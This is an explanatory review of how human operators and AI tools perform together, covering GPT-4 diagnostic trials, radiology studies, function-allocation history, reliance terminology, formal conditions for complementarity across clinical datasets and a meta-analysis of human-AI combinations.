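# People and AI as one system: how operators use AI outputs and where joint performance fails

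## What does it mean to treat an operator and an AI tool as one system?

Human-AI joint performance is the quality of the work that a person and an AI tool produce together. The operator is the person who uses, checks or supervises the tool and can act on or against its output. The output is whatever the tool presents, such as a label, a score, a text, a recommendation or a proposed action. The operator, the tool, the interface between them and the procedure they follow make up a joint system. Researchers assess that system by its results because the separate scores of the person and the model poorly predict how they perform together, as two medical trials show.

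*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a late-2023 experiment in which fifty US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written patient cases. Half could use GPT-4, a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to write answers to questions), through a standard chat window. The other half had only the usual resources, such as Google and medical reference works. Graders who did not know where an answer came from scored the candidate diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. GPT-4 alone, given a prompt the researchers had refined, scored 92%.

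A year later, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same cases and scoring with seventy other physicians, again with GPT-4. This time they followed a set procedure. The physician and the model each analyzed the case, with either one going first. The model then compared the two analyses, marked where they agreed and disagreed, and criticized both. Physicians scored 85% when the model went first and 82% when the physician did, compared with 75% for answers written before any help from the AI. The model alone averaged 87%.

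Someone who knew only the model's score, or only how physicians perform unaided, would have forecast much the same result for both trials. Everett and colleagues attribute the difference to the procedure. They are probably right, but neither team randomly assigned physicians to a plain chat window or a set procedure, the later group had more experience with chatbots, and the trials used written cases rather than real patients. Both versions of the procedure achieved augmentation, meaning the joint system did better than the operator alone. Neither achieved complementarity, which also requires doing better than GPT-4 alone. In the three GPT-4 physician trials that *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews, physicians using the model never clearly outperformed the model alone.

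*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) compared how accurately 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without the same AI's predictions. Some became more accurate with the AI and others less. Years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who would improve. Neither did unaided accuracy, though one would expect weak readers to gain most. When Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of cases and gain on another, the link between them was not statistically significant. Measuring both on the same cases makes weak readers appear to gain more, because a radiologist who happened to misjudge a case unaided will tend to do better on the second reading whatever the AI contributes. Wrong predictions by the AI did make readings worse. The model's accuracy therefore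 matters on a given case, but a hospital can't predict from its average accuracy how the AI will affect a given radiologist's readings.

The joint system also has to include more than the screen, because a notice about liability can affect how accurate the final decisions are. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) had 96 physicians diagnose ten exam cases, see advice from a newer model, GPT-5.2, and then keep or revise their answers. Only the wording about who bears responsibility differed between the four groups. Final accuracy was 59% in the control group, 60% where the physician bore full responsibility, 50% where physician and AI developer shared it equally, and 72% where a reminder about responsibility appeared whenever physician and AI disagreed. With 24 physicians in each group, the 72% is reliably different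 from the control group's 59%, but the 50% is not.

Other changes in procedure have very little effect. *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of medical imaging, found that participants were 91% accurate in a one-step workflow and 90% accurate in a two-step workflow, where they gave their own reading before seeing the AI's. The AI alone was 94% accurate. Everett and colleagues also found no significant overall difference between the two orders, though their trial was too small to detect a difference of a few points.

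### From a list of functions to a joint system

The older approach considers people and machines separately. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts (1951) and nine other psychologists considered what people and machines should each do in future air traffic control. Their answer included a list of eleven comparisons, which de Winter and Dodou (2011) reprint in full in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. According to this list, people were better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. Machines were better at acting quickly, applying force with control, doing repetitive tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, computing,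 and doing many things at once.

Taken literally, the list is a rule for function allocation, the design step that assigns each task to a person or a machine. The rule is to automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to the operator. Fitts's group stated this less flatly and warned that nobody could foresee what machines would later do. The warning was apt, since the list assigned judgment to people and GPT-4 alone has since outscored physicians by 16 points on a test that consists largely of weighing evidence for and against a diagnosis. Fitts already had doubts in 1962, when he called his attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

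A list of this kind gives each task wholly to one side, whereas levels of automation, a scheme dating to Sheridan and Verplank in 1978, allow a task to be partly automated. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee report on military uses of AI, defines the level as the amount of control or authority the AI has over a given task. Later versions of the scheme also split the task into stages (gathering information, analyzing it, deciding, acting), so one tool can rank high at one stage and low at another. GPT-4 in the two trials did a lot of analysis but took no action. Either the system or the operator can also change the level during the work.

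Critics object that such scales treat people and machines as interchangeable and fix in advance who does what. Defenders reply that levels can shift over time, that the scales give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning, and that designers have to decide how much to automate even if they reject the scales' terms.

In their work on joint cognitive systems, which culminated in a 2005 book, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, with their colleague Sidney Dekker, criticized what they called the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can take over a person's task and leave everything else unchanged. They argued that using a computer's strength gives the person new strengths and weaknesses, often ones no designer foresaw, rather than cancelling a human weakness. They therefore wanted to study the person and the machine at work together, and to design how the two coordinate.

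De Winter and Dodou are unpersuaded. They argue that theories of the whole system are hard to refute and give engineers no explicit answer on whether to automate a particular function. They also think critics have been unfair to the 1951 report, which already included concerns about lost skills and about operators who must suddenly take over. Its foreword also included a call to evaluate "the system as a whole".

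The two camps are partly addressing different problems. Someone has to decide which tasks to give the AI, and comparing its abilities with people's is a sensible start, but that comparison can't predict the result. In both GPT-4 trials, the model made suggestions and the physician decided, so the tasks were divided in broadly the same way. The trials differed in how the physician and model coordinated, which is what Hollnagel and Woods told designers to examine.

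Defence and aviation researchers came to a similar view by studying crews. Military psychologists had observed teams since the 1950s, and their successors held that a team's performance is more than the sum of what its members do individually. By 1995 researchers were discussing AI as a teammate for human operators. NASA researchers later named three requirements for a human-autonomy team: communication in both directions about goals and reasons, transparency about what the automation is doing and why, and an interface that lets the operator direct who does what. A NATO working group focused on control, and asked that the human have the freedom, time and understanding to change what the system does. In 2021 a US national commission on AI urged a sustained research program on "human-AI teaming", and the phrase is now standard in the field.

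### Three arrangements

Joint systems differ most in who acts. The 1951 report outlined the main options for air traffic control, and these apply to AI with little change.

In the first arrangement, the AI advises and the person decides, as with the physicians who used GPT-4. The AI takes no action itself, so its output, right or wrong, affects the outcome only if the operator follows it.

In the second arrangement, the AI acts and the person supervises, as a pilot does with the autopilot on. A wrong action goes ahead unless someone notices and steps in. Fitts and his co-authors thought this was one of the worst jobs to give a person. People grow inattentive when they have little to do, and an operator who has not followed the air traffic cannot make an intelligent decision about it in an emergency. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge later described related problems as the ironies of automation.

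The third arrangement divides the cases between the AI and clinicians. According to a report on the *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, the radiology researcher Pranav Rajpurkar proposes that the AI read the X-rays on which it is confident and that clinicians read the rest, with AI help only when they are unsure. This saves the most labor, but no clinician looks at the AI's cases, so the quality of those readings depends on the rule that sorts the cases.

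Real systems don't always fit the pattern in which an AI acts and a person supervises it. Some US Air Force fighter aircraft have a system that monitors the pilot and takes over the controls when it detects an imminent collision with the ground. This is consistent with the conclusion of Fitts's group that, as a rule, machines should monitor people and not the reverse.

### Reliance and its failures

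Six terms recur throughout the research. The examples in the table follow one imaginary radiologist whose software marks suspicious spots on X-rays.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | An attitude: the operator's expectation that the AI will do its job well | She tells a colleague that the software is usually right |
| Reliance | Following the output in what one does | She adds a marked spot to her report |
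| Overreliance | Following an output that is wrong | The spot she adds is only the shadow of a rib |
| Underreliance | Rejecting or ignoring an output that is right | She dismisses a mark that sits on a tumor |
| Automation bias | Using the output in place of one's own search for and weighing of evidence | She looks only where there are marks, and misses a fracture elsewhere |
| Complacency | Monitoring the system less than its actual error rate warrants | After a month without a mistake she stops checking the scans it clears, though it still misses some tumors |

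Operators' trust in an AI tool can easily differ from their reliance on it. After the session in the trial by Everett and colleagues, 99% of the physicians said they were open to using AI for complex clinical reasoning, up from 91% before. These figures measure attitudes and don't show whether the physicians relied on the model appropriately, which means following its outputs when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. One physician in the trial caught a small error, pointing out that the model had described a patient as having a fever at 99.6 °F, which is below the usual threshold.

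Automation bias and overreliance overlap, but automation bias is a way of working, while overreliance is a result, the acceptance of a wrong output. An operator can weigh the evidence carefully and still overrely, or show automation bias without making an error because the AI happens to be right. Complacency is mostly a danger when the operator's job is to monitor.

Underreliance gets less attention than it deserves. Rajpurkar's group studied 227 radiologists and found that an AI outperformed 78% of them, yet giving them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The group concluded that the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight.

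### Tool or teammate

People disagree about whether an AI system can belong to a team. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the word "teammate" because it overstates what designers can deliver and may mislead users. He prefers terms like "supertools" and "active appliances", which make clear that the system serves the operator's goals and that the operator stays in control. A more basic objection is that a team, as usually defined, must have common goals, and software has no stake in whether a patient recovers. The physician, not the software, is also legally and morally responsible for the outcome.

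The National Academies committee considered this argument and still favored the word. It agrees that a gun, a helmet or a map is not a teammate, even if a soldier depends on it, because it doesn't adjust what it does to what the soldier is doing. An AI system can be a teammate if it has some autonomy and its work and the operator's depend on each other. The committee points out that armed forces have long worked with animals, so military teams have never been limited to humans. It also sees a practical benefit in thinking in terms of a team, because this directs designers to coordination, mutual support and backup, which are needed more as the technology becomes more capable.

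In making this case, the committee concedes that the AI of 2022 fell well short of the criteria for an effective teammate. It also accepts that the human should be in charge, and denies that teammates must be equal in authority or responsibility. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what the word "teammate" will suggest to operators, which researchers can test.

The experiment by Liu and Wu comes close to testing Shneiderman's worry. Physicians who read that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developer had an average gap of 0.38 between their confidence and their actual correctness, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.15 in the control group. The experiment was small, the physicians knew which wording they had, and nobody measured how responsible they felt. It also concerned liability rather than the word "team", and the committee never proposed an equal split. Still,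 the result gives Shneiderman's worry some support, at least where talk of partnership leads operators to believe that someone else is also responsible.

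## How is joint performance measured, and when can it beat both members?

Researchers compare a joint system's score with three baselines: the operator's score alone, the AI's score alone, and the better of those two. Beating the operator's score is called augmentation, and beating the better of the two is called complementarity. A hospital whose radiologists read scans unaided needs to know about augmentation when it considers buying a tool. Complementarity matters when the hospital asks whether it gains anything from having both the radiologist and the tool. If the AI is more accurate than the operator, augmentation is easy to achieve, because the operator can simply accept every output. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* makes this point and adds that such a result leaves it unclear why a person should be involved at all, apart from legal or ethical reasons.

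Final scores show whether a joint system beat a baseline but not how. To learn how, researchers record the operator's own answer before the AI's output appears, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of reliance measures, describes as standard in recent studies. Without that first answer, researchers can't tell whether an operator whose final decision matches the AI's followed the AI or reached the same answer independently. Even with it, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, they can't learn anything about reliance from cases where the two agree from the start. The agreement fraction measures how often operators agree with the AI, and the switch fraction measures how often they change their answer after seeing its output. Both measures are common, but neither accounts for who was right.

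### Eight patterns of right and wrong

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) describes each decision on a yes-or-no question with three digits. The first is for the operator's own answer, the second for the AI's output and the third for the final decision, with 1 meaning right and 0 meaning wrong. In pattern 101, for example, the operator was right, the AI was wrong, and the operator kept the right answer. The table gives the counts for two of the paper's clinical datasets.

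| Pattern | What happened | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Both were wrong, and so was the final decision | 82 | 1,126 |
| 001 | Both were wrong, but the final decision was right | 1 | 245 |
| 010 | Only the AI was right, and the operator overrode it | 238 | 251 |
| 011 | Only the AI was right, and the operator followed it | 46 | 827 |
| 100 | Only the operator was right, but followed the AI | 21 | 540 |
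| 101 | Only the operator was right, and overrode the AI | 202 | 954 |
| 110 | Both were right, but the final decision was wrong | 11 | 173 |
| 111 | Both were right, and so was the final decision | 947 | 6,464 |

In the knee study, radiologists classified lesions on MRI scans, saw the output of a simulated AI, and then made a final decision. Of the 1,548 decisions, the radiologists alone got 1,181 right, or 76.3% (the four patterns that start with 1, 21 + 202 + 11 + 947). The AI got 1,242 right, or 80.2% (the patterns with 1 in the middle, 238 + 46 + 11 + 947). The joint system got 1,196 right, or 77.3% (the patterns that end in 1, 1 + 46 + 202 + 947). It beat the radiologists by about one percentage point and trailed the AI by about three.

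The team made 46 fewer correct decisions than the AI alone, mostly because of overrides. The radiologists overrode the AI 440 times and were right 202 times and wrong 238 times, so they would have done better never to override it.

In the colorectal study, 21 endoscopists judged video clips of lesions with a working AI tool. The joint system scored 80.2%, higher than the endoscopists alone (76.9%) or the AI alone (72.9%). The endoscopists were right 954 times and wrong 251 times when they overrode the AI, and right 827 times and wrong 540 times when they switched to its answer.

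### Two conditions for beating both members

Campagner and his co-authors turn these comparisons into two conditions, where Pr(101) is the share of all decisions that show pattern 101:

Human correction: Pr(101) > Pr(010)

Algorithmic correction: Pr(011) > Pr(100)

Human correction holds when operators who override the AI are right more often than wrong, and algorithmic correction holds when the same is true of operators who drop their own answer for the AI's. In the knee data, operators who switched to the AI's answer were right 46 times and wrong 21 times, so algorithmic correction held. Operators who overrode the AI were right 202 times and wrong 238 times, so human correction did not.

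Their Theorem 1 applies to joint systems that satisfy a rule they call agreement: whenever the operator and the AI give the same answer, that answer is the final decision. Under this rule, complementarity occurs if and only if both correction conditions hold. The proof needs little more than counting. Decisions where the AI and the joint system are both right, or both wrong, make no difference to the gap between their scores, and the same goes for the operator. That leaves:

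Joint score − AI's score = Pr(101) + Pr(001) − Pr(010) − Pr(110)

Joint score − operator's score = Pr(011) + Pr(001) − Pr(100) − Pr(110)

Agreement rules out patterns 001 and 110, in which the operator and the AI give the same answer but the final decision differs from it. The first gap then simplifies to Pr(101) − Pr(010) and the second to Pr(011) − Pr(100). Both are positive exactly when both kinds of correction hold. Beating the stronger member means beating both, so only human correction needs checking if the AI is stronger, and only algorithmic correction if the operator is stronger.

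Real operators do sometimes abandon an answer that the AI has just confirmed. Theorem 4 covers this by dropping the agreement rule. Let L stand for the net loss from abandoning shared answers, Pr(110) − Pr(001). Complementarity then occurs exactly when each kind of correction outweighs that loss:

Pr(101) − Pr(010) > L

Pr(011) − Pr(100) > L

In a study of spinal X-rays, orthopedists sometimes changed their answer even though the AI agreed with it. They abandoned 16 right answers and 10 wrong ones this way, a net loss of 6. When they disagreed with the AI, correct overrides outnumbered wrong ones by 36, and correct switches to the AI's answer outnumbered wrong ones by 33. The orthopedists using the AI therefore still easily outperformed both the orthopedists alone and the AI alone.

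Theorem 4 only rearranges the two gaps, so it holds for any set of counts. The clinical data can illustrate the theorem but can't confirm it, and the paper claims too much when it calls them an "empirical validation". The conditions are still useful for diagnosis because they show which kind of disagreement is lowering the joint system's accuracy.

An operator can rely on the AI appropriately in most cases and still not achieve complementarity. Suppose that only the AI is right in 100 cases, and the operator follows it in 60 of them. In another 30 cases only the operator is right, and the operator holds firm in 25. This operator mostly follows right outputs and rejects wrong ones. But the joint system does worse than the AI alone, because the operator overrides the AI wrongly 40 times and rightly only 25 times.

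### Seven clinical datasets and the "dominance trap"

Campagner and colleagues applied the conditions to seven datasets. In all of them, clinicians answered before seeing the AI's output. Five studies used a simulated AI, while the spinal and colorectal studies used working tools. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts. The last column shows how often clinicians kept their own answer when the AI disagreed.

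| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Joint system | Overrides, right to wrong | Kept own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76.3% | 80.2% | 77.3% | 202 to 238 | 87% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59.3% | 70.0% | 66.4% | 71 to 102 | 68% |
| Gastrointestinal bleeding risk | 73.0% | 83.5% | 77.9% | 410 to 649 | 70% |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 77.7% | 80.8% | 80.3% | 336 to 350 | 74% |
| Spinal X-rays | 78.8% | 77.8% | 88.2% | 45 to 9 | 56% |
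| Ulcerative colitis | 82.6% | 80.0% | 84.2% | 494 to 345 | 73% |
| Colorectal lesions | 76.9% | 72.9% | 80.2% | 954 to 251 | 47% |

Complementarity appeared in three of the seven: spinal X-rays, ulcerative colitis and colorectal lesions. In all three, the clinicians were more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate, and human correction failed each time. Algorithmic correction held in all seven.

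The paper calls this pattern a "dominance trap". It argues that when the AI is much better than the clinicians, the joint system can fail to beat the AI alone because clinicians don't pick out the cases where the AI is wrong. The discussion section links this to overreliance, in which clinicians lean on a strong AI, correct it less, and waste what they could contribute.

Deference to the AI doesn't explain the four failures well. In those cases, clinicians kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements, and the AI was usually right when they did.

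Arithmetic explains part of the trap. When the AI is more accurate than the operator, it is right in most of their disagreements, so an operator who overrides it at random will be wrong more often than right. The radiologists in the knee study were right in 223 of their 507 disagreements with the AI. Random overrides would therefore have been right 44% of the time, and theirs were right 46% of the time. The endoscopists in the colorectal study were right in 58% of disagreements but in 79% of their overrides, so they could tell, to some extent, when to override the AI. These studies did not experimentally vary the accuracy gap between the AI and the clinicians, so they can't show whether a more accurate AI makes clinicians worse at choosing when to override it.

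### Errors that don't coincide

A joint system has little chance of beating both members if they make the same mistakes. Suppose the operator and the AI each get 80% of yes-or-no cases right. If they err on the same cases, they never disagree, and neither can correct the other. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 4% of cases, and an operator who settled every disagreement correctly would get 96% right.

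Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, estimated how strongly human and machine judgments correlate. They had 145 people and five image-recognition networks sort 4,800 distorted pictures into sixteen categories. The underlying confidence of a person and a network correlated at about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two networks. In their model, combining two equally good members whose judgments correlate at ρ strengthens the signal by a factor of √(2/(1+ρ)), so a correlation of 0.7 improves it by about 8%, a correlation of 0.4 by about 20%, and a perfect correlation not at all.

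Their test of complementarity differs from the usual one in that a statistical model combined the answers, no operator made the final decision, and a mixed pair had to beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks. Mixed pairs did so only when the person and the network were about equally accurate. Zero correlation would allow a larger gap in accuracy, but a large enough gap would still rule out any gain. The networks also predate today's models, so the figure of 0.4 may not apply to current ones. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the method to language models and estimates the correlation from its own data.

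Low correlation between human and AI errors gives the joint system a chance to beat both members, but operators may not take it. In the knee study, the radiologists and the AI were both wrong 83 times, compared with about 73 expected if their errors had been independent. Their errors were almost unrelated, yet the joint system still did worse than the AI. In the colorectal study, the joint system beat both members even though they shared 1,371 errors, about twice the 660 or so expected under independence. Campagner et al. argue that complementarity depends on "functional de-correlation" between human and AI errors, but their own data suggest that how operators handle disagreements can matter more.

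### Discrimination and threshold

An operator can handle disagreements badly by switching too rarely or too often, or by switching in the wrong cases. Signal detection theory separates these faults. *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners* explains it with a family doctor who must decide which patients to refer for possible cancer. The doctor refers a patient when the apparent need exceeds some threshold. A higher threshold means fewer unnecessary referrals but more missed cancers. To reduce both errors, the doctor has to get better at telling patients who need referral from those who don't. The theory calls this ability discrimination or sensitivity and measures it with d′, the distance in standard deviations between the average apparent need of patients who need referral and that of patients who don't.

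The same reasoning applies when an AI output contradicts the operator. Switching to a right output is a hit, and switching to a wrong one is a false alarm. The radiologists in the knee study had a hit rate of 16% and a false-alarm rate of 9%, which gives a d′ of about 0.3. The endoscopists in the colorectal study had rates of 77% and 36%, for a d′ of about 1.1. They switched more readily than the radiologists and were much better at judging when to switch.

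If the radiologists had changed only their threshold and kept the same d′, their best policy would have been to switch in about three-quarters of disagreements, assuming the theory's standard assumptions hold. The joint system would then have made about 1,243 correct decisions instead of 1,196, about the same as the AI's 1,242. To beat the AI by a useful margin, the radiologists would also have needed better discrimination.

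The knee result looks fairly typical. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks that ranged from detecting skin cancer to detecting fake videos. When the AI contradicted people, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.4. Berger and colleagues conclude that people are too poor at telling right advice from wrong and also use too little advice.

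Researchers can also measure d′ on the task itself, to see whether an AI changes how well operators can tell cases apart or only how readily they say yes. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, twenty participants' d′ was highest when the computer aid was correct, lower without the aid, and lowest when the aid was incorrect. The incorrect aid therefore made participants worse at telling cancer from its absence, rather than only shifting their threshold for saying yes. By contrast, *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* found no clear change in d′ when volunteers received prior information about whether two faces belonged to the same person.

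Many AI systems also attach a confidence score to each output, which helps the operator only if it tends to be higher for right outputs than for wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows mathematically that a less accurate AI can lead to better final decisions than a more accurate one if its confidence scores separate right outputs from wrong ones more sharply. This result depends on a model of decision-making, and real operators may not use the scores as the model assumes.

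### An ideal decision-maker as the benchmark

A joint system can beat both members and still make poor use of them. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) adds a benchmark above the usual baseline, which is the better member's score. The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the operator's answer and the AI's answer. She knows how likely each answer is to be right given this information, and always picks the one with the better expected payoff. No real operator choosing between the two answers could expect to score higher. The difference between her score and the baseline is the value of complementation. If it is small, even ideal choices between the answers would improve little on the better member.

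The method then divides the real operators' shortfall into two parts. It starts from their reliance level, the share of disagreements in which they end up with the AI's answer. Next it calculates what the ideal decision-maker would score if she had to follow the AI exactly that often but could choose the cases. The drop in her score under this restriction is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too much or too little overall. The gap between her restricted score and the operators' actual score is the discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

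Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment by Gagan Bansal and others in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. In every condition, the joint system had outperformed both the people alone and the AI alone. Bansal's team found that adding explanations of the AI's answers brought no improvement, and suspected that participants relied on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that participants had captured only a small part of the possible gain. They did follow the AI too often, but this accounted for very little of the shortfall, and nearly all of it was discrimination loss. Participants therefore needed help telling which of the AI's answers to doubt, and a general warning to trust it less would have achieved little.

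In another of the reanalyzed experiments, Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker would barely have outscored it. The failure to reach complementarity there is therefore weak evidence of how well the participants used the AI.

When every case is unique, as with written reviews, the main estimates exaggerate how well the ideal decision-maker could do, because they assume she could have known the outcome of each recorded case. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which gives a more cautious estimate, and their conclusions held.

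*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) proposes a stricter baseline, the better of the two answers in each case. At least one member was right in 94.6% of cases in the knee study and 87.0% in the colorectal study. None of the seven clinical datasets shows complementarity by this standard. Ferrario proves that no procedure that only chooses between the two answers can beat this baseline. A blend of two numerical estimates can, however, be better than either. If the operator estimates 8, the AI estimates 12 and the truth is 10, their average is exactly right. For yes-or-no decisions, the stricter baseline is more useful as an upper limit than as a pass mark, because no operator can know in advance which answer is right every time.

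### Is complementarity the right test?

In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) object to treating complementarity as the gold standard. As researchers usually define it, complementarity is a yes-or-no verdict on one dataset that they can reach only once they know the right answers. It compares the joint system only with its own members, so two poor members pass if they do slightly better together than either does alone, and a system with a perfect AI can never pass. The verdict also doesn't depend on the size of the gain or the resources needed to achieve it.

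In the clinical datasets, the joint system scored 80.3% on small-bowel inflammation and 80.2% on colorectal lesions, yet only the colorectal system achieved complementarity. The tasks differ, but a reader told only whether each system achieved complementarity would imagine a much bigger difference in quality. Reporting how far the joint system scored above or below its better member solves this problem. That gap was −0.5 points for small-bowel inflammation, +1.6 for ulcerative colitis, +3.4 for colorectal lesions and +9.4 for spinal X-rays.

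The dependence on one dataset is harder to fix. The largest gain, on spinal X-rays, comes from only 288 decisions, and it could change after a software update or as users gain experience with the tool. Ordinary accuracy figures have the same limitation, so this is no reason to prefer the AI's score alone. Ferrario and colleagues suggest treating past complementarity as one piece of evidence that a procedure is reliable, alongside outside validation, training and monitoring after each update. That seems right, though it gives a hospital no rule for weighing a strong result on one of these against a weak result on another.

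Whether the joint system beats both members can depend on how much weight each type of error gets. Suppose that on 1,000 scans, a radiologist alone misses 25 tumors and raises 75 false alarms, the AI misses 20 and raises 60, and the joint system misses 10 and raises 80. If all errors count equally, the totals are 100, 80 and 90, so the joint system doesn't beat the AI. If a missed tumor is as bad as ten false alarms, the totals are 325, 260 and 180, and the joint system beats both. Complementarity can account for this because researchers can compare weighted losses instead of error counts. The eight patterns don't allow such weighting, since they record only whether an answer was right.

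Ferrario and colleagues also define a net gain, Δ − λc, where Δ is the improvement over the better member, c is the cost of the interaction, and λ is the smallest improvement per unit of cost that an institution will accept. If using the AI added two minutes to every decision, each additional correct decision would take about 21 extra minutes on the spinal X-rays and about two extra hours on ulcerative colitis. Whether two hours is too much depends on the harm a wrong decision does and on what else the clinicians could be doing, so institutions may reasonably set λ differently.

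For these reasons, Ferrario and colleagues advise regulators not to make complementarity a legal requirement. Such a rule could favor weaker tools, because in the seven clinical datasets, complementarity appeared only where the AI was less accurate than the clinicians.

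## How often do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

In the largest collection of experiments so far, people and AI together beat the better of the two in 140 of 315 comparisons, or 44%. These comparisons all come from decision tasks scored by accuracy, and are part of the meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024).

A search of three research databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 found 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. A paper had to describe an original experiment and report scores for people alone, for the AI alone and for the two together, with enough detail to calculate how much the scores varied. The 74 papers contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons, since many experiments had several conditions. In over 95% of the joint systems, a person made the final decision after seeing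 the AI's output.

The need for an AI-alone score ruled out much of the early work on generative AI, where researchers often reported only how people did with and without the tool. It also ruled out tasks that a person or an AI can't do alone, although working together may help most on those tasks.

The researchers compared results on different scales using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A negative g means the joint system did worse than the baseline. The table gives the pooled results with 95% confidence intervals.

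| Comparisons | Number | Joint system against the better member | Joint system against the person alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| Person stronger than the AI | 121 | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) | 0.40 (0.25 to 0.54) |
| AI stronger than the person | 249 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | 0.74 (0.63 to 0.85) |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) | 0.65 (0.54 to 0.76) |
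| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) | 0.52 (0.11 to 0.93) |

On average, the experiments found that people working with AI did better than people alone, but not better than the better of the two. The gain over people alone is probably exaggerated, because the researchers found signs that studies in which the AI helped people were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the two.

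The overall average of −0.23 depends heavily on which tasks researchers chose to study. The AI was the stronger member in about two-thirds of the comparisons. The average was −0.54 in those comparisons and 0.46 in the ones where the person was stronger, so an even split would have put the overall average near zero.

The −0.23 is a loss relative to picking the better of the human and the AI every time, which an organization can only do if it has measured both. It's also easy to misread as a loss compared with using the AI alone. MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, an article for managers, says that the combinations did not outperform AI on its own. They scored higher than the AI on average (g = 0.30), though the interval runs from −0.03 to 0.62, so this could be chance.

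Creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, had better results than decision tasks, and the difference was statistically significant. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that creative work mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI can fill in. But the creation result is based on only 34 comparisons, and its confidence interval includes zero.

The sample largely predates current language models because the search ended three months after the release of GPT-4. Average results against the better member improved from −0.56 in 2020 to 0.11 in 2023, but the 2023 figure isn't reliably different from zero. The trend may not continue, because as models improve, the AI will be the stronger member on more tasks, and the joint system tended to fall short on tasks where the AI was stronger.

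### Fake reviews and birds

In one experiment in the sample, Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across several tasks, but two of the tasks had opposite results.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the AI's help, people judged 14 more reviews correctly out of every 100. They would have gained another 4 by accepting every output.

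Participants could have reached 69% without any idea of when the AI was right, by siding with it in a random 78% of disagreements. That would have closed 78% of the 18-point gap between people alone and the AI alone (55 + 0.78 × 18 ≈ 69). They may have sided with it less often and chosen slightly better than chance, but we can't tell from the scores. With the birds, random choices could not have produced more than 81%, so to reach 90%, participants must often have known which answer to believe.

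The reviews offered about as much room for improvement as the birds. If people and the AI made errors independently, both would be wrong on about 12 of 100 reviews (0.45 × 0.27) and 5 of 100 birds (0.19 × 0.27). Someone who always picked the right answer when either had it would then score 88% on the reviews and 95% on the birds, which is 15 and 14 points above the better of the two.

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. This is plausible, since someone who scores 55% at telling real reviews from fake ones has little basis for overruling the AI. But part of the pattern in the meta-analysis is simple arithmetic, as in the seven clinical datasets.

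### Did participants have a chance to learn?

People might learn when to trust an AI if they found out who had been right, but few experiments have given them that chance. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only 10 included conditions with outcome feedback, where participants learned the correct answer after each case. A typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice or feedback.

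They then compared results, with and without feedback, against those of the better member. The ranges in brackets are 95% credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals.

| Comparisons | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Those where the AI explained its outputs | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

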